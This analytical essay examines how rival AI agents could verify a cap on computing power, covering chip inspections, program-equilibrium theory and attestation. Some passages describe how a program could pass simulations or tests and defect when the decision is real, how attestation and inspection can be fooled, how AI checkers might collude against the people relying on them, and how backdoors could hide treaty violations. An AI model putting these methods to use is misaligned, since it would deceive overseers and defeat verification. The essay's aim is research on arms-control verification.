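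Unequal ceilings make counting errors more dangerous to the smaller party. If inspectors can miss 5 per cent of what either side holds, A can hide 300 units, equal to 15 per cent of B's total, while B can hide only 100, less than 2 per cent of A's.

Software agents can get around an equal cap by copying themselves. If every agent may hold 2,000 units, an agent and its copy can claim 4,000. A country can't gain a second quota this way. A treaty between agents would have to add up everything under one party's control and decide when two agents with the same goals count as one party.

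### Checking the inventory

Once the parties agree on a unit, checking declared holdings is mostly bookkeeping, though finding undeclared machines is a separate and harder problem. The draft treaty would give each state 120 days to bring all its larger clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers.

Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 5 per cent of the chips at a site did not match the register, a random sample of 59 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 1 per cent did not match, inspectors would need a sample of about 300 for the same chance.

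After that, inspectors have to account for every change in the number of chips. A site that starts with 10,000 chips, receives 800, sends away 300 and destroys 500 should still have 10,000. If inspectors find 9,900, the owner must explain where the other 100 went. Under the draft, states would give at least 14 days' notice of a transfer, let inspectors watch it, and update their registers at least every 90 days. A broken chip would count as a working one until the treaty's technical body had certified its destruction.

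Between visits, seals and cameras can show whether someone has opened a rack or swapped a chip. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. It also checks the design of nuclear plants for hidden rooms or pipes, including by visiting them during construction. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same at data centres, where a hidden room could hold an undeclared cluster.

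Verifying a cap on chip ownership at declared sites requires little more than counting the chips. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors don't need to know what a chip is doing if they are only checking how many chips its owner has. Owners could therefore keep their work private, although they would still have to reveal where their machines are.

### Checking what the machines did

A cap on use, such as the draft's limit on training runs, requires inspectors to work out what the chips have been doing. Baker and colleagues propose comparing the time the machines were active with the time the owner's declared work should have taken. Power meters can give the first figure. For the second, the owner provides records of its workloads, and inspectors re-run random parts of them on computers they trust, to see whether they get roughly the same results. They can then calculate:

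chip-hours explained = operations declared ÷ (a chip's maximum operations per hour × the fraction of that maximum it achieves).

Declared work is hard to convert into chip-hours because chips can run at anywhere from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of their maximum speed, depending on the work and the hardware. Suppose a site has run 1,000 chips for 1,000 hours, or a million chip-hours. If inspectors assume the chips ran at 50 per cent of their maximum, the declared work accounts for the whole million. But if the owner secretly achieved 60 per cent, it finished the work in about 833,000 chip-hours and had 167,000 left for something else. If inspectors instead assume 60 per cent to be safe, an honest owner whose chips ran at 50 per cent will be unable to account for 167,000 chip-hours.

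Baker and colleagues suggest helping slower owners become more efficient, though rival agents might not want to help each other this way. They also suggest looking for unexpected patterns in power use, which could reveal a new method. Inspectors could try to estimate the number of operations from power use, but the estimate would also depend on the type of operation, memory use and cooling. Meta found that its training speed for one model varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day.

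### How much of this is ready

Scher and Thiergart estimated that states could set up a chip registry and start physical counts in less than a year, and jointly monitor data centre perimeters in less than two years. They estimated two to four years for chips whose approximate location can be verified through timed signals exchanged with known servers.

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. In one of their schemes, states would install simple verification devices in data centres and build a separate data centre that all sides trust to check sensitive records. The five-year estimate allows for fast improvements in software and for training spread over many small sites, both of which would make verification harder.

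Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features inside AI chips, and two use external devices that record either the chips' communications or physical signals such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. The researchers think states could start using the layers that rely on people fairly soon, but that cheats could probably get around the technical layers until those are much further developed. Precise metering might need a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of sensors.

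A 2024 study estimated that the best secure on-chip controls would take two to five years to develop. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and thought the controls would take another two to five years.

The broad agreement between these four proposals is weaker evidence than it looks, because Aaron Scher worked on three of them and Miles Brundage on two. Many of the technologies the proposals describe have yet to be built or tested against serious attempts to cheat.

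### What might not work for superhuman agents

Three of Baker and colleagues' layers depend largely on large AI projects involving many people, any of whom might talk. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce these numbers. An agent that ran its sites with copies of itself would have no staff to interview, and a copy that shared its goals would have little reason to inform on it.

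Tracking new chips is practical because few companies can make them. In 2024 fewer than 20 factories produced the most advanced ones, so inspectors could register each chip before it reached a data centre. Scher and Thiergart warn that superintelligent AI might invent other ways to make advanced chips. They think it is probably futile to try to design mechanisms now that would withstand such systems. Inspectors could still account for chips, since any chip that leaves a site must go somewhere, but rivals would have to find every factory before they could trust the totals.

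The proposals also work best when the hardware is in large data centres. Even now, 5,000 H100s need only about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and better methods of distributed training make it easier to spread work across small sites. An agent could honestly declare a million such sites and its rivals would still be unable to inspect enough of them. The draft treaty deals with this by making states move their chips into fewer places on request, but an AI agent that had spread out its hardware to survive a surprise attack would have good reason to refuse.

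## Conditional agreements between programs that read each other's code

Inspectors can count all of an agent's machines and still not know what it will decide to do with them. Better counting would not help in the two-agent example, because A's decision has no effect on B's, and A does best by exceeding the cap whatever B does.

Suppose instead that each agent leaves its decision to a program, and each program reads the other's code before it acts. If A submits a program that exceeds the cap, B's program can detect this and exceed the cap too. A then gets 0 instead of 3 for exceeding the cap, so it does better by keeping to the cap and getting 2.

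Game theorists call this a program game or an open-source game. Let *p* be A's program and *q* be B's. Each program takes the other's code as input, so A's action is *p*(*q*) and B's is *q*(*p*). The payoff table gives the result as before. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a set of programs, one for each player, where no player gains by submitting a different one. Most research on these games uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the two actions are called "cooperate" and "defect". Here they mean keeping to the cap and exceeding it.

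A program that reads another program's code can make a conditional commitment, such as "I will keep to the cap if and only if you are bound to keep to it too". The commitment binds an agent only if the agent runs the code it shows, and the results on program games all assume that it does.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest program that makes the cap stable checks whether the other program's code is identical to its own. It can do this because a program can contain a full description of its own text. Programmers call such programs quines. The program keeps to the cap if the code matches and exceeds it otherwise. When both agents submit this program, each gets 2. If A submits anything else, B's program exceeds the cap and A gets 0 at best.

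*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot and traces it to papers from the 1980s. Because CliqueBot compares only text, two versions that differ by one renamed variable will defect against each other, even though they would treat every other program the same way. A population of such programs would be close to what the paper calls "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

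Two agents could avoid this by agreeing on one text in advance and both submitting it, much as states sign identical copies of a treaty. But neither could then fix a bug in its own copy without breaking the agreement, and a third agent that joined later would have to adopt the text exactly.

### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that would also cooperate with differently written code, as long as that code cooperated back. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Nobody can exploit FairBot, provided its rules of proof never lead to a false conclusion, because it cooperates only with programs that will do the same.

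The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots are paired. Each will keep to the cap if it can prove that the other will, so each one's decision seems to depend on the other's. Both keeping to the cap would fit their code, and at first sight so would both exceeding it.

Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, settles the matter. It applies to any claim P and a proof system such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If the system can prove the statement "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", then it can also prove P itself. This is surprising because the statement seems safe to assume for any claim, yet the system can prove it only for claims that it can also prove outright.

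Let P be the claim that both FairBots keep to the cap. If a proof of P existed, each FairBot would find it and keep to the cap, because the proof shows that the other will. A proof of P would therefore make P true. The system can prove this from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. Both FairBots then find the proof and keep to the cap.

Let *a* mean "A's program keeps to the cap" and *b* mean "B's program keeps to the cap". Let □*x* mean "there is a proof of *x*" and ⊢ mean "the system proves". Löb's theorem is that if ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P. The argument has four steps.

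1. ⊢ □*b* → *a* and ⊢ □*a* → *b*, from the code of the two programs.
2. ⊢ □(*a* ∧ *b*) → (□*a* ∧ □*b*), because a proof that both keep to the cap also proves it of each.
3. ⊢ □(*a* ∧ *b*) → (*a* ∧ *b*), from steps 1 and 2.
4. ⊢ *a* ∧ *b*, by Löb's theorem.

The two FairBots do not need the same code, or even the same programming language, because the argument uses only what each program does when it finds a proof.

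A real program can't search through proofs forever. In 2019 Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) use this theorem to study programs that try every proof of up to *k* characters. Their version of FairBot is DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), and two copies of it cooperate once *k* is large enough.

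The limit on proof length can change the outcome. The mirror-image program, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Against a program that always defects, a CUPOD limited to 10 characters cooperates and loses out, because no proof is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

FairBot also keeps to the cap with a program that always keeps to it. Barasz and colleagues think this is wasteful, since exceeding the cap would earn 3 instead of 2. Their PrudentBot requires a second proof, that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, but exploits unconditional cooperators. An agent that limits itself unconditionally therefore gives agents running programs like PrudentBot a reason to outgrow it.

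### Cooperating after a simulation

If the other program's code is hard to understand, running it may be easier than proving anything about it. But if A's program simulates B's, which simulates A's, and so on, neither ever reaches a decision. Caspar Oesterheld's solution, from 2019, was to let chance end the chain. His program, the ε-grounded FairBot, has two rules:

1. With probability ε, keep to the cap without looking at the other program.
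2. Otherwise, simulate the other program as it reads this one, and copy what it does.

When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations stops at the first simulation that follows rule 1. That simulation keeps to the cap, and each program above it copies that choice, so both agents keep to the cap. Each chain contains 1/ε runs on average, which is 20 if ε is 0.05.

The two-agent example shows when this is stable. Keeping to the cap always costs an agent 1, and the other's keeping to it is always worth 3. Suppose B submits Oesterheld's program, and A submits one that keeps to the cap with probability *x*. B's program keeps to the cap outright with probability ε. The rest of the time it copies a simulation of A's program, which keeps to the cap with probability *x*. A's average payoff is

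3[ε + (1 − ε)*x*] − *x* = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*x*.

If ε is below 2/3, this rises with *x*, so A does best by always keeping to the cap, which gets it 2. If ε is above 2/3, A does best by never keeping to the cap, which gets it 3ε, more than 2. At exactly 2/3, A gets 2 whatever it does. So two agents that both submit the program are in equilibrium whenever 0 < ε ≤ 2/3. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the same limit for a table in which every payoff is 1 higher.

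A smaller ε reduces the payoff from cheating but makes the chains of simulation longer. At 0.05, a program that always exceeds the cap gets an average payoff of only 0.15. The calculation also assumes that A's program can't distinguish a simulation from the real decision. If it could, it would keep to the cap in simulations, exceed it in reality and get a payoff of 3.

Two agents designed separately might well use different methods, but Oesterheld proved that they can still cooperate. DUPOC, PrudentBot, the ε-grounded FairBot and a fourth program, which searches for a proof that its own cooperation implies the other's, all cooperate with one another. PrudentBot needs a small adjustment, because the ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates even with a program that always defects. The program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself cooperates with none of them.

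Simulation can fail when there are three agents. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that a program simulating two others starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. If ε is below one half, that average is more than one, and the simulations may multiply without end. Simulating one randomly chosen rival doesn't always work either. If B exceeds the cap in A's simulation, B may only have been punishing C, and A can't tell which of them to punish.

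One solution is to give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, so that they all simulate to the same depth. Rival agents would then need a source of randomness that they all trust.

### Many stable agreements, including bad ones

Tennenholtz's main result is a folk theorem. As Cooper and colleagues state it, a set of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if the players can produce them, on average, by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random. They are individually rational if each player gets at least as much as it could secure even when the others try to minimize its payoff.

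In the example, each agent can guarantee itself at least 0 by exceeding the cap. The theorem therefore allows many outcomes, including the one in which both keep to the cap and get 2. If B always keeps to the cap and A keeps to it only half the time, A averages 2.5 and B averages 0.5. Programs can make this deal stable by checking each other's code for the agreed text and exceeding the cap if they find anything else, since an agent that backed out would then get at most 0. The reverse deal, with 0.5 for A and 2.5 for B, is just as stable.

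Letting programs read each other's code adds good equilibria to the game, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium too. If B submits a program that always exceeds the cap, A can do no better than exceed it as well.

The theorem doesn't predict which equilibrium the agents will reach. If A and B submit programs for different deals, each choosing the one that gives it 2.5, neither program finds the text it checks for, so both agents exceed the cap and get 0. This is Clifton's miscoordination problem, which reading each other's code does not solve.

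The theorem also relies on programs that compare text, which are fragile. Cooper and colleagues' simulation-based programs can achieve nearly all the same payoffs if they share a source of randomness. They prove that no simulation-based program can achieve them all without such a source.

### Eight programs in competition

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of which programs win out. It uses the same payoffs as the two-agent example, and its main library has eight programs.

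| Program | What it does | When two copies meet | Its action against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always keeps to the cap | Both keep to it | Keeps to it |
| DefectBot | Always exceeds the cap | Both exceed it | Exceeds it |
| TitForTatBot | Simulates the other program against CooperateBot and copies it | Both keep to it | Exceeds it |
| DBot | Simulates the other program against DefectBot and does the opposite | Both exceed it | Keeps to it |
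| OBot | Keeps to the cap only if the other program would do so against both CooperateBot and DefectBot | Both exceed it | Exceeds it |
| EBot | Exceeds the cap if the other program would keep to it against DefectBot; otherwise keeps to it if the other passes one of two further tests | Both keep to it | Exceeds it |
| DupocBot | Keeps to the cap only if it finds a proof that the other will | Both keep to it | Exceeds it |
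| CupodBot | Exceeds the cap only if it finds a proof that the other will | Both exceed it | Exceeds it |

CupodBot keeps to the cap unless it finds a proof that the other program will exceed it, while DupocBot exceeds the cap unless it finds a proof that the other program will keep to it. Counterintuitively, two copies of CupodBot both exceed the cap, and two copies of DupocBot both keep to it. Löb's theorem explains both results. In CupodBot's case, a proof that both copies will exceed the cap would make them exceed it. By the theorem, it follows that such a proof exists, and the copies find it.

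Duclaux and colleagues also solved the open problem of what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Each program is the other with the two actions swapped. Swapping the actions throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so one program's search succeeds exactly when the other's does. The programs must therefore take opposite actions. No opponent can exploit DupocBot, so it exceeds the cap while CupodBot keeps to it.

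The researchers proved their results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. The proofs settle 34 of the 36 pairings in the library, counting each program with itself. The other two, DupocBot against DBot and against EBot, depend on how long a proof has to be to show that a search for proofs of a given length will fail, which is an unsolved problem in logic. For their main results, the researchers assume that no such proof fits within the programs' limits. They then repeat the analysis on the opposite assumption.

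This game has 21 extreme equilibria, and all its other equilibria are mixtures of these. In 16 of them both players always keep to the cap, and in four both always exceed it. In the remaining one they both keep to it with probability 11/18 and get a payoff of 1.5 each. In every equilibrium where both players always keep to the cap, each uses DupocBot with probability at least 1/9, and no other program is indispensable.

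The researchers simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs spread, to see which equilibrium would emerge. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation. Under the opposite assumption about the two unsettled pairings, 95.9 per cent of populations did. The share was 97.5 per cent after they added two "troll" programs, each of which cooperates with every program except one named program.

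This is encouraging, but it covers only part of the problem of choosing an equilibrium. None of the eight programs demands the larger share of an unequal deal, so A and B can't clash over whose preferred agreement to adopt. A population also tries its programs many times, while two agents negotiating over a cap might get only one attempt.

### Partial transparency

Rivals will seldom see all of each other's code, so Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs with incomplete information. Each program receives the probability that it faces each of the eight opponents. These probabilities are higher for programs that behave like the true opponent in one version, and for programs with code similar to the true opponent's in another.

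The transparency level is the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that this information removes. At 0 the program learns nothing, and at 1 it knows which opponent it faces. Each program also has a caution level. At a caution level of 0.8, it keeps to the cap only if there is at least an 80 per cent probability that its opponent is one it would keep to the cap with if it knew who the opponent was.

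Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With caution 0.8 and information about behaviour, the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47 was for everyone to exceed the cap. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. Identifying one program out of eight takes three bits of information, so the two levels differ by 0.03 bits. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was possible.

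| Caution | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information about behaviour | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Information about code | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1 |

Programs that require certainty need full transparency. Below the transparency thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except at a few low levels of transparency, where they cycled between programs and cooperated about a fifth of the time.

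These numbers are weak evidence about real agents. Sudden jumps are expected with only eight programs that each switch actions at a fixed probability. The thresholds also depend on how simply the programs use their information. The true opponent always has the highest probability, so a program that knew this could identify its opponent at any transparency above zero, but the eight programs only add up the probabilities. Under the opposite assumption about the unsettled pairings, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold.

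More cautious agents seem to need to see more of a rival's code before they cooperate. An agent that could lose everything by misjudging a rival will probably be very cautious, so the agents that most need an arms limit may also demand the most access.

Duclaux and colleagues worry that AI systems meant to check one another will collude against the people relying on them, so they suggest limiting what such systems can learn about each other. The openness that would let AI agents agree on a cap could also help them agree on other things, including collusion.

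### When a change of conduct leaves no trace

Duclaux and colleagues' theorem about undetectable deviations holds regardless of their choice of programs. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program it might submit and anything it learns about its opponent, it could substitute a program that looks the same to the opponent and takes whichever action the player wants. If both players have undetectable deviations, the program equilibria in which neither player randomises between programs produce exactly the same outcomes as the ordinary game's equilibria in which neither randomises between actions.

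To prove this, suppose A and B submit programs that both keep to the cap. A then replaces its program with one that looks the same to B but exceeds the cap. B's program receives the same information as before, so it still keeps to the cap, and A gets 3 instead of 2. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium. In the two-agent example, the only equilibrium outcome left is for both to exceed the cap.

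An inspection can therefore reveal a great deal about an agent and still be useless for this purpose. B might learn the size of A's program, its programming language and nine tenths of its code, but that doesn't help if the remaining tenth determines whether A keeps to the cap. Testing A's program without reading its code has the same weakness, because A can submit a program that behaves well on the test cases and differently when the decision is real.

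However, A may not need to reveal everything. The theorem no longer applies if B can see the part of the program that controls A's decision, even if the rest stays secret. It is less clear whether A could separate the two parts, because an agent's decision may depend on most of what it knows.

### Language models that read code

Until recently, people wrote nearly all the programs in these games, sometimes with poor results. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the three best programs in an open tournament in 2013 ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models can now read and write these programs.

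Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand such programs. They collected 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing names, and 84 per cent of the time when they replaced every name with a meaningless string. Programs that made random choices were harder to judge.

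An agreement can survive an error rate of 12 per cent. Suppose A and B each misjudge the other this often, independently, and keep to the cap only when they judge that the other will. Two honest agents then average 1.76 each instead of 2. A cheat that B mistakes for honest 12 per cent of the time averages 0.36, and B would have to make that mistake about 59 per cent of the time for the cheat to do better than an honest agent. However, nobody wrote the 239 programs to fool a reader. Models of late 2026 would read code better than o4-mini, but they would also write misleading code better.

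Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other over ten matches. After each match, both sides saw the other's code and wrote a new program. The researchers told some copies to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive copies attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints regularly, but they did not do much better than their opponents.

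The programs relied on their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler, and most ended up close to "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move. Much of the cooperation in this experiment therefore came from repetition, which does not help when the first betrayal is fatal.

The researchers also calculated which kinds of agent would spread in a larger population. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's coins, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

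Glass wrote nine strategies as short documents in plain English instead of code. A language model read two at a time and decided whether the first would share a sum of money with the second or take it all. The strategy that shared only with those that would share with it came first, the one that always shared came eighth, and the one that always took came last. In this game, receiving a share was worth about five times what it cost to give one.

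When two copies of the winning strategy meet, their text is consistent with both of them sharing or both of them taking, as with FairBot. The language model's output was that they would share, but no theorem guarantees this. Glass's experiment also used one neutral reader to interpret both sides' documents, whereas two rival agents would each interpret the documents themselves and might disagree.

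The strategies that came second and third both cooperated conditionally, but they took from each other. One punished anyone who was generous to exploiters, and the other punished anyone who took from the generous. Agents that agree to be fair to each other may still come into conflict over how to treat a third party.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models only how similar they were to the other player in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Without this information, all but the oldest model defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated once similarity reached somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity, but not at all at 100 per cent.

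Many models reasoned that a similar player would probably make the same choice as they did. This differs from a conditional commitment because it binds neither side. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. A rival that planned to cheat could present such a score as easily as an honest rival could, so the theorem about undetectable deviations implies that this cooperation would fail.

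### From toy programs to agents with resources

It took 159,000 lines of Lean to analyse DupocBot, which is only a few lines long, and eleven other small programs. An advanced AI agent may be a neural network with an enormous number of parameters. Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about the output of a large network may be difficult or impossible. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call a network's parameters incomprehensible to other agents, and have language models write strategies as readable programs instead. Duclaux and colleagues hope that research on the internal workings of networks will eventually help to close the gap between analysing small programs and analysing large networks.

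B could simulate A without understanding A's network, but it would need a complete working copy of A. This would expose A's secrets and perhaps its weaknesses. B would also need enough computing power to run a rival as large as itself, possibly many times, while staying within a cap on that power.

The programs in these games choose once between two actions, but an agent under a cap has to keep to it for years while it learns, repairs itself and meets unforeseen situations. Even a perfect prediction of its first decision would not show what it will decide after many changes to its code, unless the agreement also controls those changes.

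In a program game, each program receives the other's true code as input. A program that enforces a cap must also rely on information about the world, such as how many chips its rival has, and some of that information may be wrong. If B's program exceeds the cap whenever its sensors report a violation by A, one faulty sensor could start the arms race both sides wanted to avoid.

The most promising approach may be for agents to keep most of their code out of the agreement. A and B could each give a short program control of their power supplies. Each program would cut power to any machines above the cap for as long as the other program did the same. These programs could be simple enough for a rival to read, and perhaps to prove things about, even if the agents themselves are not. B would still have to establish that A's machines obey only this program.

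## Whether the code shown is the code in control

Suppose A shows B a program that keeps to the cap. B can rely on it only if the program is really A's, it runs on the machines that control A's resources, B can work out what it will do, and nothing will later change it or act in its place. B has to check each of these separately, because A could be honest about three and cheat on the fourth.

### Is the program genuine?

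Clifton's idea is to let rivals inspect copies of each other, but an agent could hand over a fake. Nothing in a file proves that the agent runs it, and research on program games simply assumes that the code shown is the code in use. Superhuman agents might find a way to prove that a copy is genuine, but they might also find new ways to fake one, and nobody knows which would be easier.

B could read A's code directly from the computers that A uses to negotiate, but A might keep a stronger version elsewhere, or an idle copy set to start on a certain date.

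Even if the source code shown is genuine, the machine may run something different. A program called a compiler turns source code into an executable, which contains the instructions the machine follows. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described how he had altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the login program of the Unix operating system, it added a password that would let him in. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he made a second alteration that caused the compiler to insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He then deleted both from the source. Neither the login program's source code nor the compiler's now showed any tampering, but every new compiler still contained both alterations.

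Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people who use untrusted code. A similar attack happened in practice in 2015, when a tampered version of Apple's programming tools put malicious code into more than 4,000 apps, by one security firm's estimate.

That case comes from *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, which also explains the best remedy. Suppose B doubts A's compiler, which A says compiled itself.

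1. B compiles the source code of A's compiler with a different compiler, which B chooses.
2. B uses the resulting compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. B compares the second result with the executable that A uses.

The executable from step 1 will normally differ from A's, because different compilers produce different instructions. But if A is honest, the two executables do the same job, so they should produce identical output from the same source. If the files in step 3 match bit for bit, the source code accurately describes A's executable. If A's compiler contains a hidden addition, the files will differ, because B's compiler would not have added it.

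The check requires a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input. B's compiler must also not contain a matching trick, though it can have many other faults. B can choose its compiler after A has chosen its own, so A would struggle to tamper with both. Wheeler tested the method on four compilers, one deliberately corrupted. Developers later used it on GNU Mes, a small compiler from which people can build a whole operating system, and got identical results on three systems. Wheeler notes that this increased confidence only somewhat, because all three systems used versions of the same compiler.

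If the check passes, B can read the source code instead of the executable, but B still has to understand it. The method is little help with neural networks, which have no source code in this sense. B could repeat A's training to see whether it produces the same network, but this would take about as much computing as the original. If A has learned from years of its own experience, it might lack the complete record B would need.

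### Is it running on the machines that matter?

Attestation is evidence, usually cryptographic and rooted in hardware, of which program a machine is running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works on current AI hardware. When a machine starts, the hardware measures the software it loads and signs the measurement. B can trace the signature to the manufacturer and compare the measurement with the program it inspected. The main processor and the AI chips each produce a report, and the AI chips do not release the keys for exchanging data until the checks succeed.

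Cloud companies already sell machines with these features. But *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI systems while they run, found that Google's and Amazon's AI model services don't offer attestation to their users, and that Anthropic and OpenAI don't document it. According to the review, companies could comply within two or three years if a regulator required attestation. Showing in detail what work a machine has done is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that this is not yet possible without seeing the customer's code or data, although the technology is getting closer.

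The measurement covers the software the machine loaded at launch. An agent that learns will change after that, and its behavior may depend on memories that were not measured.

Attestation also requires B to trust the chipmakers instead of A. *PAL*M* (2026), a method for attesting properties of large AI models, assumes that Intel's and Nvidia's hardware works as described, and excludes physical attacks such as swapping the AI chips. These assumptions may suit a cloud customer worried about the provider's software, but they don't suit B, because A owns the machines and can open them whenever it likes. SecurityWeek reports that researchers with physical access defeated attestation on current Intel, AMD and Nvidia systems. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't meant to withstand physical attacks.

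If A makes its own chips, trusting the signature means trusting A, so B has to check the hardware itself. How to check whether a scan of a finished chip matches its published design is an open research problem, according to Baker and colleagues. Wheeler thinks double-compiling could apply to hardware, but that testing whether two chips are identical is fundamentally harder than testing whether two files are. Researchers have shown that effective sabotage can involve a single logic gate among the billions on a chip. New X-ray methods might eventually image a whole chip without damaging it.

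*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey which found that no single technique gives enough assurance about a chip against a highly capable adversary. The paper proposes a system that needs no chip trusted by both sides. Devices on every cable between a data centre and the outside world compute a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the data that passes through. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the owner can watch the same line to check that nothing else leaks out. The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the owner must supply the matching data to a separate facility, which checks it against the declared work without showing it to the inspector. If the owner misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one.

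Someone would still have to watch the building for extra cables and transmitters. The design also aims to stop the results of hidden computing from leaving, but doesn't directly prevent the computing itself. That makes sense when a company wants to smuggle out a newly trained model. But an agent that runs inside the data centre might do its secret planning there and need to send out only a few bits, such as a signal to begin.

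Both methods are better at showing that A ran a particular program than that it ran nothing else. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that ruling out significant rule-breaking work at a data centre requires verified claims about all or nearly all the significant work done there. Even those claims would not show what the machines control. A could run the agreed program, with perfect attestation, on a computer connected to nothing important. B would also have to trace the wiring from that computer to A's power supplies and factories, and check that no other computer could control them.

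### Can B work out what it will do?

No method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever exceed the cap. Suppose a program called Checker could do this. A could then write a program that runs Checker on its own code, exceeds the cap if Checker predicts that it won't, and keeps to the cap if Checker predicts that it will exceed it. Checker would be wrong either way, so it can't exist. Computer scientists call this question undecidable.

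This problem is less serious for a treaty, because B doesn't need a method that works for every program. It can refuse to sign unless A uses a program that B can check. For example, A could have a short program control its power supply and give B a proof that the program always cuts the power when a meter reads above the limit. Checking the proof is routine, even if finding it was hard. Programmers who want their code to be understood can usually avoid the techniques that make programs unpredictable.

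However, the proof covers only what is stated in it. It can't show that the meter is accurate, or that A isn't building a second power station. Nobody knows how to write "A will keep to the spirit of the agreement" as a statement about a program, let alone prove it.

### Reading a neural network

An agent based on a neural network is harder to verify, because training sets its parameters and nobody designed them to be understood. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that advanced AI systems may remain at least as opaque to one another as human brains are. People share an evolutionary history that adapted them to judge one another's honesty, while two AI systems may have been developed in completely different ways.

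The essay compares this with the nematode worm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons people still mostly do not understand, despite having 86 billion of their own. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an agent inspecting a network would have every parameter and could run the network as often as it liked. Scientists have a map of the worm's connections but not their strengths, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the essay.

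Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a network do. They can now link many of these parts to particular concepts, and can sometimes trace how the parts combine to produce an answer. This gives evidence about what a network is doing with a given input, but it can't yet show that the network will never break an agreement. That claim covers every situation the network might encounter, and the parts that would cause a violation may be inactive in every situation the inspecting agent tests.

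There may also be no short description of an agent's willingness to fight. Clifton suggests that in a very complex agent, it could depend on so many factors that one could discover it only by running computationally demanding simulations of what the agent would do. B would then learn little beyond the cases it simulated.

Recent work is more precise about the narrower question of whether an inspector can find a backdoor, a hidden feature that lets someone with secret knowledge change a network's behaviour. For example, a treaty might use a neural network to judge whether sensor readings show a violation. If one party had trained the network, a backdoor could let that party disguise its own violations while the network worked normally for everyone else.

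### Backdoors that an inspector cannot detect

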